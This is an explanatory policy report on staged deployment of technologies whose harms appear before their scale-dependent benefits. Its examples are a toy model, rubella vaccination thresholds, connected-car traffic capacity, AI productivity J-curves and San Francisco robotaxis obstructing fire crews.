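# Staged AI Deployment When Harms Come Early and Benefits Need Scale

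## The problem: a pilot that looks bad and a promise that needs scale

Staged deployment means giving a new technology to a few people or places first, then widening its use step by step as evidence comes in. Vaccine makers, driverless-car companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all do it in some form, and regulators often insist on it. If a technology turns out to be dangerous, it is better to find out while few people are using it.

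Staged deployment runs into trouble when a technology does harm from the start but brings most of its benefit only once many people use it. Its pilot will show more harm than benefit even if the technology would be a great success at full scale. A technology that will never do any good may produce the same figures. A regulator who judges by the pilot may therefore stop something valuable, but one who dismisses it, trusting that the benefits will come with scale, may keep expanding something that never helps anyone.

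The British historian of science David Collingridge argued that society knows too little about a new technology's harms to control it early, and that by the time it knows enough, too many people have a stake in the technology for control to be easy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates this dilemma and notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete, while the harms are delayed and diffuse. Here the order is reversed, with harms visible early and the benefit not yet visible. Part of Collingridge's warning still applies, because a deployment that has grown large while everyone waited for its benefit will have acquired investors, staff and customers who want it to continue.

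### Terms

*Exposure* is the amount of use that can cause benefit or harm. It is measured in doses for a vaccine, miles for a car, and users or queries for a chatbot. The California Department of Motor Vehicles notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports more than 9 million miles of road testing in one year.

A *stage* is a period in which exposure stays within a stated limit on number, place, use or class of user. The limit can be very tight. Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) describes a permit that let Cruise carry paying passengers, with a safety driver aboard, on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour. Its competitor Waymo received a permit for any hour and up to 65 miles per hour. Neither could drive in heavy fog or heavy rain.

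A *checkpoint* is a decision to expand, hold, shrink or stop a deployment, based on evidence chosen in advance. Choosing it in advance matters because someone who picks the evidence after seeing the results can nearly always find some that favours continuing.

A *scale-contingent condition* is a duty or limit that applies because a deployment has reached a certain size or its operator asks to expand it to that size. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discuss two kinds of threshold that lawmakers might use for AI, one based on the amount of computation that goes into a model and the other on the number of people who use it. Of these, only the user threshold ties a duty to exposure, because a model can cross the computing threshold before anyone uses it.

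There are also two ways to find out about a technology's harms and benefits. *Learning by doing* means finding out through use, and *learning by waiting* means finding out through tests, research or the passage of time, without wider use. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a trade-off in which learning by doing risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can then scale back, while learning by waiting delays any benefits. Economists' advice depends on which kind of learning they assume. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023) models a society that learns about risks over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) assumes that regulators learn from adoption itself, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption because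 the harms come to light sooner. Much also depends on *reversibility*, the degree to which people can undo a stage and its effects after bad news.

### Two programmes with one record

Suppose a government can set a programme's coverage, *s*, anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent of the population. The numbers that follow are invented amounts per year, in arbitrary units.

Starting Programme A causes a harm of 2, and each percentage point of coverage adds 0.02, so the total harm at *s* per cent coverage is 2 + 0.02*s*. The benefit is zero up to 60 per cent coverage and 0.3(*s* − 60) above that. The net benefit, meaning benefit minus harm, is therefore −2 − 0.02*s* up to 60 per cent coverage and 0.28*s* − 20 above it.

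A pilot at 5 per cent coverage has a result of −2.1. If the government expands coverage twelvefold, to 60 per cent, the result worsens to −3.2. The curve turns upward only after that, crossing zero near 71 per cent and reaching +8 at full coverage.

Programme B has exactly the same harms, but its benefit never arrives.

| Coverage (%) | Harm, A and B | Benefit of A | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
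|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 0 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| 30 | 2.6 | 0 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| 60 | 3.2 | 0 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| 65 | 3.3 | 1.5 | −1.8 | −3.3 |
| 80 | 3.6 | 6 | +2.4 | −3.6 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 12 | +8.0 | −4.0 |

The two records are the same up to 60 per cent coverage. An official who thought A and B equally likely before the pilot should still think so after it, and after every expansion until coverage passes 60 per cent. A bigger or more careful pilot at 5 per cent would not help, since it would only measure the −2.1 more precisely. Extrapolating the trend would not help either, because a straight line through the results at 5 and 60 per cent gives −4 at full coverage, which is right for B but wrong by 12 for A.

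The government could therefore make two errors. It could stop A after the pilot, which avoids a yearly loss of 2.1 but gives up a gain of 8, or it could expand B to everyone, which increases the yearly loss from 2.1 to 4. These sizes come from the invented numbers, so they don't show which error is worse in real life. People are more likely to notice the mistake of expanding B, because it eventually leaves the government with a large, disappointing programme. If the government stops A, it will never see the gain of 8 and will probably remember the decision as prudent.

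The example is easier than reality in one respect, because everyone in it knows that the threshold is at 60 per cent coverage. At 65 per cent, A still does more harm than good, but it is visibly doing better than B. An official who doesn't know the threshold and sees no benefit at 65 per cent cannot rule out that it will start at 80, and a supporter of B can always claim that the threshold is a little higher.

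Vaccination is a real example of the same gap in the evidence. Vaccinating one person can also protect others by slowing the spread of the disease. But Manski (2014), in *Vaccine Approvals and Mandates Under Uncertainty*, points out that an ordinary randomised trial measures illness only at the vaccination rate used in the trial. A health planner has to choose between rates without having observed what would happen at the others.

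Some well-known proposals for staged regulation address uncertainty about harm, so they do not resolve this difficulty. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system may go straight to the public or must begin in a sandbox (a limited trial under supervision), and then use the trial's results to release the system or withdraw it. That is sensible if the open question is how much damage the system does. For A and B, a sandbox at 5 per cent coverage would measure the damage correctly but would not help the regulator choose. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the payoff from a good technology starts at zero and rises with scale. Their model does not cover Programme A, because a good technology in it never shows a loss at any scale.

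### Late, hidden or merely promised

When a pilot shows harm and little benefit, its defenders tend to say that the benefit needs scale. They may be right, but two other situations can produce much the same results, and each calls for a different response.

Some benefits do need scale. A *threshold benefit* is small or absent until use passes a certain level, whereas a *proportional benefit* comes with each unit of use. Programme A has only a threshold benefit, but most real technologies have both kinds. A vaccine, for example, typically protects the person who receives it at any level of coverage, and also protects other people once enough of the population has had it. A claim that a benefit needs scale can be tested by asking whether one user would gain more if many others used the technology too. If not, a small deployment should already show some of the gain.

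Other benefits exist from the first day but are hard to measure. In Waymo's company post *From the road* (2026), the head of a San Diego foundation for older people credits driverless taxis with helping older riders do more. If that is right, the benefit began with the first such ride, and crash counts would not capture it. Such cases need a better measure at the present scale, because more exposure would add to the harm without improving the measure.

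It can be hard to tell whether a benefit is delayed or just unmeasured, but researchers have done so in at least one case. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to study AI in American factories, using data for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained later. The researchers attribute the early loss to real adjustment costs, "not just mismeasurement", because they could observe those costs directly: more half-finished goods in stock, spending on robots, and fewer workers. The later gains went, on average, to early adopters that got through the initial losses, so they are not a forecast for every firm. The delay here is time since adoption, so a regulator can't infer from it that the gains needed scale, in the sense of depending on how many other firms had adopted AI.

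In other cases, such as Programme B, the benefits are only promised. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that many past technologies did not fulfil their intended purpose. It also gives a reason to discount developers' confidence. Scientists and private laboratories are often the best placed to judge a new technology, but they often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully. Even if no developer lies, one who sincerely expects the benefit at 60 per cent coverage and one who merely hopes for it will make the same request to expand, so the regulator needs evidence beyond their enthusiasm.

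### How three technologies pass from small to wide use

Vaccines have the most settled route. In the United States, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page *How Vaccines are Developed and Approved for Use*, a new vaccine goes first to 20 to 100 people, then to 100 to 300, then to 1,000 to 3,000, in trials that look for side effects and for evidence that it works. The Food and Drug Administration then decides whether to license it, and an expert committee and the CDC's director decide whether to recommend it and for whom. Elsewhere, each country's officials review the trial data and make their own decision, according to the World Health Organization's *How are vaccines developed and produced?* (2025). Monitoring continues after introduction, and health authorities use the results to adjust how they use the vaccine. Licensing brings a large jump in exposure. Manski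 describes approval as a choice between a vaccination rate of zero and whatever rate the health-care system then produces.

California has one of the most explicit sequences for deploying driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the rules approved in April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the total for a light vehicle at 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service. The company must also prepare a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated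 use. Afterwards, the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather, or revoke the permit. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), governs passenger service. CPUC (2022) barred companies from charging fares in its pilot with safety drivers, but under CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* they can charge fares at the deployment stage. Companies also add their own stages. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported in September that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in San Diego and Tampa. By mid-October, anyone there could hail a car. Such a sequence can lead to service at large scale. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September 2026.

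A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It has no equivalent of trial phases or minimum mileage to complete before wide use. Most of the decisions belong to the developer, which tests the model, may open it first to its own staff or selected customers, and chooses when to offer it to everyone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year. Most such measures were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench useless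 rules if they act too early and leave society open to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Exposure can grow very quickly, and at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to the same report. Bommasani and colleagues see a need for a system for reporting harms after release, since even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them.

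## Benefits that wait for scale, and benefits that do not

Whether a small first stage misleads a regulator depends on how the benefit grows with exposure. If B(s) is the total benefit at exposure s, then a proportional benefit has B(s) = bs for some constant b, so a pilot with a hundredth of the users brings a hundredth of the benefit. A threshold benefit stays at or near zero until s reaches some level s*, which was 60 per cent coverage for Programme A.

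Many benefits fall between proportional and threshold benefits. One way to place them is to divide the benefit per unit of use in the pilot by the benefit per unit of use at full scale. This ratio is 1 for a proportional benefit, and 0 for a threshold benefit if the pilot stays below the threshold. A ratio of 0.05 means that each unit of use in the pilot brings a twentieth of the benefit it would bring at full scale. Nobody can calculate the ratio from the pilot alone, because the full-scale benefit has not been observed yet. But a regulator can ask what mechanism is supposed to make the benefit depend on scale, and check whether it is real.

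### Herd immunity

Epidemiologists can calculate one such threshold from R0, the average number of people one infectious person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune and people mix evenly, each case infects R0(1 − p) others on average. An outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which means p must exceed 1 − 1/R0.

Measles has an R0 of about 16, according to a note by the *BMJ* editor Abi Berger published with Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam's *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece* (1999). Its herd immunity threshold is therefore 15/16, or 94 per cent. Rubella spreads less easily. *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024) cites recent estimates of its R0 that typically lie between 2 and 3 across Africa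 and much of Asia. An R0 of 3 gives a threshold of 67 per cent. Since one dose of rubella vaccine works in about 95 per cent of people, a country would need about 70 per cent coverage to reach that threshold.

What waits for this threshold is the end of sustained transmission. Much of the benefit comes sooner, as a simple model shows. Suppose that people live for L years on average, that a share p of newborns receive a perfect vaccine, and that the disease has settled at a steady level. Each case then infects exactly one other person, so the share of people who can still catch the disease must be 1/R0. Let λ be the yearly risk of infection for someone in that group. New susceptible babies must balance the people who leave the group through infection or death:

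(1 − p)/L = (1/R0)(λ + 1/L), which gives λ = [R0(1 − p) − 1]/L.

The risk to an unvaccinated person falls in a straight line as coverage rises, and reaches zero at the herd immunity threshold. With an R0 of 10 and an average life of 60 years, vaccinating half of all newborns cuts that risk from 15 per cent a year to under 7. Total infections also fall by one for each newborn vaccinated, so the number prevented is proportional to coverage up to the threshold. But coverage has to reach the threshold to eliminate the disease or to stop a new outbreak from taking off.

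### Rubella, where partial coverage can do harm

For some diseases, harm can rise even when infections fall. Rubella is usually mild in children, but infection early in pregnancy can kill the fetus or cause congenital rubella syndrome, which can damage a baby's hearing, eyes, heart and development. The total harm depends on how many women catch the virus while pregnant, and a vaccination programme can increase that number while reducing infections overall.

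Without a vaccine, most girls catch rubella in childhood and are immune by the time they have children. If a programme vaccinates half of all infants, fewer children carry the virus, so an unvaccinated girl is more likely to grow up without having had it. But the virus still circulates, and she may catch it when she is pregnant. Epidemiologists call the resulting rise in congenital rubella the "paradoxical effect".

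The formula for λ shows when to expect it. An unvaccinated woman reaches 25 without infection with probability e^(−25λ), so the yearly chance that a 25-year-old woman catches rubella is (1 − p)λe^(−25λ). The table gives the results for an average lifespan of 60 years. They are long-run averages from a very simple model, not estimates for any country.

| Newborns vaccinated (%) | Yearly infections per 1,000 women aged 25, if R0 = 10 | The same, if R0 = 3 |
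|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 14.5 |
| 30 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| 50 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| 70 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 0 |

With an R0 of 10, vaccinating half of all newborns nearly doubles infections among these women, and the programme is better than no vaccination only above about 74 per cent coverage. With an R0 of 3, any coverage helps, because many women were already reaching adulthood without having been infected. The minimum safe coverage can therefore be anywhere from zero to quite high, depending on R0, which someone has to measure.

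Greece probably experienced the harmful version. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues reconstructed events from published studies and official records. The combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine went on sale around 1975, and doctors began giving it to one-year-olds, at first in private practice. The government did not systematically try to reach high coverage or to protect teenagers and young women. Coverage stayed below 50 per cent throughout the 1980s. Among pregnant women in Athens, the share without immunity rose from 12 per cent in the early 1970s to 36 per cent in 1990–91.

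A large epidemic followed in 1993. The average patient was 17 years old, compared with about 8.5 in the early 1960s. Doctors reported fewer cases than in the 1983 epidemic, but more people aged 15 or over fell ill. Investigators then confirmed congenital rubella in 25 babies (24.6 per 100,000 live births), at least seven of whom died. This was probably the largest outbreak of congenital rubella in Greece since 1950.

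This evidence is weakest in its comparison with earlier years, because Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella and doctors may have missed cases after previous epidemics. Lambach and colleagues write only that the effect "may have been observed" in Greece and in Costa Rica. Still, the age of patients and the share of women without immunity both rose, as the theory predicts, and it's hard to see what else would have caused both.

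### The rise and fall of the 80 per cent condition

The World Health Organization (WHO) responded to this danger by setting a minimum level of vaccine coverage. Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter, in *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction*, trace the theory behind it to a 1981 paper by Knox. In 1983, Anderson and May estimated the critical coverage for England at 55 per cent. Researchers assumed that poorer countries would need higher coverage, partly because early estimates of R0 were as high as 11 in Ethiopia and 16 in the Gambia.

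In 2000 WHO recommended rubella vaccine for countries that could achieve at least 80 per cent coverage, as shown by their coverage with measles vaccine. In 2010 its Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE) agreed to count vaccination campaigns as well as routine doses, and advised countries to start with a catch-up campaign for children up to about 15. SAGE confirmed this policy in 2020. Under this policy, countries were advised to start only if they could reach high coverage, whereas most limits in staged deployment keep a technology small until it is proven.

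SAGE recommended lifting the condition in September 2024, and WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, September 2024* (2024) gives the reasons. R0 and fertility vary too much between regions for one threshold to suit them all. The 80 per cent threshold was also too cautious and rested on outdated assumptions about R0 and how countries introduce the vaccine. It was keeping the vaccine out of countries that already had most of the world's congenital rubella, to avoid a theoretical increase in cases.

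Better measurement had undermined the old number. Lambach and colleagues report that a team in Nigeria used blood samples from about 40,000 women and children to estimate a national R0 of 3.3 to 4.1. The lowest vaccination coverage that would avoid an increase in congenital rubella ranged from 0 to 76 per cent across states. Waiting was also becoming more dangerous, because as birth rates fall, the virus spreads more slowly and people catch it later in life, even without a vaccine. Ferrari and colleagues project that each 10 per cent fall in the birth rate raises the rate of congenital rubella by around 10 per cent.

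SAGE still treated coverage as important. It kept the initial catch-up campaign, and follow-up campaigns until routine coverage reaches 90 per cent. Ferrari and colleagues modelled the 19 countries that had not introduced the vaccine by the start of 2024. Every scenario, including routine vaccination with no campaigns, reduced total congenital cases over 30 years. But if follow-up campaigns stopped, yearly cases in some countries rose above the no-vaccine level after 14 years or more. This is good evidence for starting vaccination, though it comes from models, and nobody will be able to check the projections for later years against real cases for a long time.

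It is hard to say whether the condition did more good than harm while it lasted. Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues report in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination* that the number of countries using the vaccine rose from 132 in 2012 to 179 in 2024. Modelled congenital cases fell from about 101,000 a year to 27,000. Most countries therefore introduced the vaccine under the old rule. The 15 countries still without it in 2024 had about 21 million infants aged 12 to 23 months, and an overcautious threshold would have harmed mainly countries like these.

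### Cars that need other cars

A technology may also depend on its users meeting one another. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to keep a car at a set time gap behind the vehicle in front. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) adds a radio link between the two vehicles, so the car behind can react sooner and follow more closely, which lets a lane carry more cars.

In 2012 Shladover, Su and Lu simulated highway traffic with different shares of vehicles using ordinary adaptive cruise control or cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). They used the following gaps that ordinary drivers had chosen in a road test. Ordinary adaptive cruise control hardly changed lane capacity. CACC increased it greatly, but only once a moderate to high share of vehicles had it.

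A highway lane carries at most about 2,200 vehicles an hour, according to *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2010). That is one vehicle every 1.64 seconds. Suppose this spacing halves when one car with cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) follows another, and otherwise stays the same. If a share p of cars have CACC and traffic mixes at random, the chance that a given car and the one ahead of it both have CACC is p². The lane's capacity is then 2,200/(1 − 0.5p²) vehicles an hour.

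Shladover, Su and Lu also found that cheaper "vehicle awareness devices", which let a car without CACC broadcast to the car behind it, could bring the gain sooner. If every car without CACC had one, a CACC car could always follow closely, and the capacity would be 2,200/(1 − 0.5p).

| Cars with CACC (%) | Vehicles an hour, other cars silent | Vehicles an hour, other cars broadcasting |
|---|---|---|
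| 0 | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 2,211 | 2,316 |
| 20 | 2,245 | 2,444 |
| 50 | 2,514 | 2,933 |
| 80 | 3,235 | 3,667 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 4,400 |

These figures do not come from the 2012 simulation, and merging and lane changes would reduce them on a real road. However, the assumed spacing is not extreme. The US Department of Transportation's *California study finds cooperative adaptive cruise control reduced headways from 2.05 seconds* (2018) summarises a simulation of city intersections in which the time between vehicles fell to 0.80 seconds and the flow rose from 1,400 to 3,000 vehicles an hour.

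If the other cars do not broadcast, a 10 per cent share adds 11 vehicles an hour, while full adoption adds 2,200. The benefit per unit of use at 10 per cent is therefore a twentieth of the benefit at full adoption. The benefit has no sharp threshold, but an official looking at a 10 per cent pilot would see almost none of it. If the other cars do broadcast, the same pilot provides more than half of the eventual benefit per unit, although someone would have to fit devices to the other 90 per cent.

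Another way to get benefits that need scale is to concentrate the users in one place. *Traffic Flow Impacts of Converting an HOV Lane Into a Dedicated CACC Lane* (Xiao, Wang and van Arem, 2020) starts from the finding that cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) improves traffic flow only marginally when few vehicles use it, and studies what happens if a carpool lane admits only CACC vehicles. On a road with five equally busy lanes, 20 per cent of the traffic could fill one lane. The gains depend on the share of CACC vehicles in that lane, so a city could test for them without first changing most of its cars.

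Evidence from real roads is more limited and mostly concerns drivers. In the 2010 report, Shladover and colleagues gave early results for 12 members of the public who drove with both systems. With CACC, the drivers strongly preferred the shortest gaps, which supports the simulations. But they tended to switch the systems off in very dense traffic, because neither worked in stop-and-go driving. This counts against the simulations, since extra capacity is most valuable on crowded roads. The capacity gain itself remains a prediction, because 12 drivers are too few to fill a lane.

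### Investments that take time to pay

A firm that buys a new general-purpose technology usually has to retrain people, reorganise work and collect data before it gets much in return. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms spend labour and money on this preparation, but accountants don't record most of it as investment, so measured productivity falls or grows too slowly at first. It rises later, when the preparation starts to produce output. In this account, part of the early dip is mismeasurement, but the study of American factories by McElheran and colleagues found real losses too.

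More recent evidence is mixed. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how deeply 510 large American companies had adopted AI in each year from 2016 to 2025, based on the companies' annual filings. Outside the technology sector, the results look like a J-curve. Profit margins were 2.7 percentage points lower when a firm used AI only in particular products or processes than when it used none, and 12.6 points higher when AI was deeply embedded in the business.

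The evidence for the later gain in this J-curve is stronger than the evidence for the early loss. When Yu and colleagues allowed for trends within each sector, the early loss was no longer statistically significant, while the gain from deep adoption remained. But only 19 firms outside the technology sector had reached the deepest level, and firms that expect to gain the most may be the ones that adopt most fully. Technology firms showed no clear J-curve. The researchers also found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They treat these results as correlations.

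Even a well-established J-curve would be a weak argument for rapid expansion, because the delay again depends on time since adoption. A hundred firms can go through the whole curve while everyone else waits, so a regulator could give the first users more time instead. The argument for expansion is stronger where users share the investment. For example, few companies would build a national network of hydrogen stations for a hundred cars, so those drivers would get little benefit however long the trial lasted.

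### Benefits that arrive with the first user

Many technologies deliver at least some of their benefits before they reach scale. A driverless car that crashes less often than a human driver, as Waymo says its cars do based on their crash record, makes the road safer from its first mile, even if it takes millions of miles to measure the difference. The direct protection from a vaccine also does not depend on how many other people take it. The 2024 SAGE meeting considered a vaccine that pregnant women take to protect their babies from respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of serious lung infections. WHO reports that it prevented 70 per cent of severe cases needing medical care in the babies' first six months.

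AI offers both kinds of benefit. A good translation helps its reader even if nobody else uses the model. But one argument for giving many people a model that finds software flaws is that they will patch programs everyone relies on.

The same product can bring a proportional benefit in one programme and a threshold benefit in another. For example, vaccinating infants of both sexes against rubella protects future mothers largely by reducing the spread of the virus, which is why low coverage can backfire. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues contrast this with vaccinating adolescent girls, which hardly affects how the virus spreads, so each dose protects one woman without raising the risk for anyone else. Vaccinating only girls will not eliminate rubella, but a country that can reach just 30 per cent of them can still do some good. When a developer says that a technology needs scale, that may be true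 only of the way the developer plans to introduce it.

### What to ask when someone says a benefit needs scale

A regulator can start by identifying the gains in the developer's forecast that a lone user would get. If the forecast consists mostly of these and a pilot with enough data shows none, adding users is unlikely to help.

For the rest of the forecast, the developer should be able to explain how one person's use makes the technology more valuable to another, and roughly how much use it takes for this to matter. An epidemiologist can answer with R0, and a traffic engineer with the chance that two equipped cars meet. If the developer cannot name any such quantity, the regulator has no way to find out whether the promise is false. It also matters who measured the quantity and when, since WHO's 80 per cent condition outlasted the estimates behind it.

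Benefits also differ in where they need scale. If a benefit depends on the share of users in one lane, town or company, the developer can try to reach that share in a single place. If it depends on how long people have been using the technology, the regulator can run the pilot longer without enlarging it.

Finally, the regulator should ask what happens if growth stops halfway. With connected cars, road capacity would rise less than hoped. But partial rubella vaccination in a country with a high R0 may lead to more babies with birth defects than if the programme had never started, so the regulator needs to know before the first dose whether the country can reach and maintain high coverage.

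## Harms that come first, and harms that appear only later

A pilot can be misleading about harm as well as benefit. The ratio used above to compare a pilot's benefit per unit of use with the full-scale figure can also be calculated for harm. If the ratio is above 1, the technology looks more harmful in the pilot than it will be at full scale, and if it is below 1, it looks less harmful.

The table gives this ratio for a pilot with 1 per cent of full-scale use. The patterns are simplified, and most real technologies combine several of them.

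| How the harm changes with use | Example | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cost, the same at any scale | Training fire crews | 100 |
| Harm per unit falls with the square root of total use so far | Software faults that engineers fix | 10 |
| A single disaster, which one user in 100,000 would cause (full scale is a million users) | Misuse of a powerful tool | 9.5 |
| Same harm from every unit | A side effect with a constant risk per dose | 1 |
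| Total harm grows with the square of use | Vehicles getting in each other's way | 0.01 |

### Why harm can come before benefit

Engineers find many of a new product's faults only through use. These faults do harm with each unit of use, but the rate of harm falls with experience. According to CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023), Cruise told a hearing in August 2023 that its driverless cars in San Francisco had got stuck and needed a retrieval crew about once every 11,500 miles since January, but only once every 30,000 miles in June. The total can still rise while the rate falls. If the rate halves while the mileage triples, the number of stuck cars rises by half.

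Other harms come from introducing the technology at all. City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides from the same hearing, includes Waymo's statement that it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters. A city needs much of this training whether it has ten driverless cars or a thousand. The burden is a one-off for each company, and city officials complained that Cruise and Waymo each required separate training because the industry had no standard. One-off burdens make up a larger share of total harm in a pilot than in a full deployment. In Programme A, the fixed harm of 2 was 95 per cent of all harm at 5 per cent coverage and half at full coverage.

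Institutions also take time to adapt. A city official told the hearing that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because California law required them to hand the ticket to a driver. Under the California DMV's April 2026 rules, police can send the company a notice instead, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Until an institution adapts, more use brings more of this sort of harm. The harm then drops suddenly, and when it drops depends more on lawmakers than on how many miles the cars have driven.

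Misuse is different because one user may be enough to cause a disaster. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), gives the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which someone could repurpose to design chemical weapons. If each user independently has a chance *q* of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster among *n* users is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For *q* = 1 in 100,000, that is 1 per cent with 1,000 users, 63 per cent with 100,000 and almost certain with a million. Experience reduces the danger only if the developer learns to block misuse. Choosing the first users carefully may help more than limiting their number.

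### Robotaxis and fire engines in San Francisco

In June 2022 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to run a commercial service with 30 driverless cars at night in part of San Francisco. That month, someone at the San Francisco Fire Department wrote on an incident report, "These things are going to hurt someone." *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023), from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), counts 92 reports of unplanned stops in traffic lanes between 29 May and the end of 2022, most of them involving Cruise. The stops lasted from minutes to hours, and 15 per cent involved several cars at once.

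The number of reports grew quickly in 2023. According to San Francisco (2023), the city's application for a rehearing of the CPUC's later decision, firefighters had documented 18 cases of interference by the time the city commented on a draft decision published in May. Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters* reported at least 39 for the year by June, and the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, reported 55 on 7 August. Mission Local (2023) reports that the department filed these cases as "Unusual Occurrences" until June, when it renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The city also logged almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, including those unrelated to emergencies.

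Some cars stopped outside fire stations, so dispatchers had to send engines from farther away. Others blocked streets and forced fire engines to reverse or go around the block. Cars also drove into emergency scenes, and one ran over a hose that firefighters were using at a fire.

At the time of the hearing, Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at once, while Cruise had about 300 at night and 100 by day. Both companies said the problem was small and shrinking. Cruise counted 177 retrievals in almost 2.1 million miles. It said two of them involved emergency crews and neither impeded the crews. Waymo counted 58 events with a passenger on board in the first half of the year, four of them with emergency crews present, and said the rate per mile in June was 80 per cent lower than earlier in the year.

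These figures conflict with the fire department's less than they seem to. The companies counted only cars that somebody had to retrieve, so they would have left out a car that blocked a fire engine for several minutes and then drove off. A city official said the retrieval counts included none of the handful of incidents she had recently discussed with the companies. Total incidents could also have risen while the rate per mile fell, because the fleets were growing and had started to operate in busier conditions. One veteran firefighter told Mission Local that the cars used to come out only after 2 a.m., when crews could easily drive around them, but "Now they're out in the daytime."

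The fire department's reports are good evidence that driverless cars got in its way, but poor evidence of how often. Firefighters may have missed many cases early on and reported them more carefully later. The companies had better data, but they withheld much of it from the city.

### A crash has a victim, but an avoided crash does not

Some harms seem to come before the benefits only because they are easier to see. Suppose a driverless fleet injures two people in its first year and prevents five injuries that human drivers would have caused. It has done more good than harm from the start, but the two injured people can be identified and may sue, while nobody will ever know who the other five were. Vaccines have the same problem when a rare side effect makes an identifiable person ill.

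Economists and psychologists have studied whether people care more about identified victims than about victims known only as statistics. Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that the public will send money to save one sick girl but will not mourn a slight rise in deaths from worsening hospitals. In 2007, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and a chance to donate to charity. Those who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14.

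Later research suggests a much smaller effect. In 2016 Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, so identifying the victim explained about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in people's responses. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference. Most of these studies are about charitable giving, so they are weak evidence about how regulators decide.

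The San Francisco hearing only partly fits the theory. Cruise said that its cars had 54 per cent fewer collisions than human drivers in similar conditions. Nicholson said of her 55 reports, "if it's your family, it's a lot." But she had no named victim either, and a commissioner noted that none of the reported incidents had caused an injury. The danger was that a delay might lead to a death, since Nicholson pointed out that a fire can double in size in a minute. Three days later, the CPUC approved unrestricted commercial service for both companies.

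Officials' decisions may depend more on what they choose to record than on sympathy. According to Firehouse, state regulators tracked robotaxi collisions but not incidents in which robotaxis blocked streets or fire engines, a harm firefighters saw every week.

### One fault in every car

Other harms barely show in a small deployment. All the cars in a fleet typically run the same software, so they may all fail for the same reason. *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, describes a fleet as sharing "a single driver", whose good driving and mistakes both multiply as the fleet grows.

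Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on a given day. If the cars stall independently, about one will stall each day, which a tow truck can handle. If one shared fault stalls them all, the long-run average is the same, but no cars will stall on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 will stall on the remaining day.

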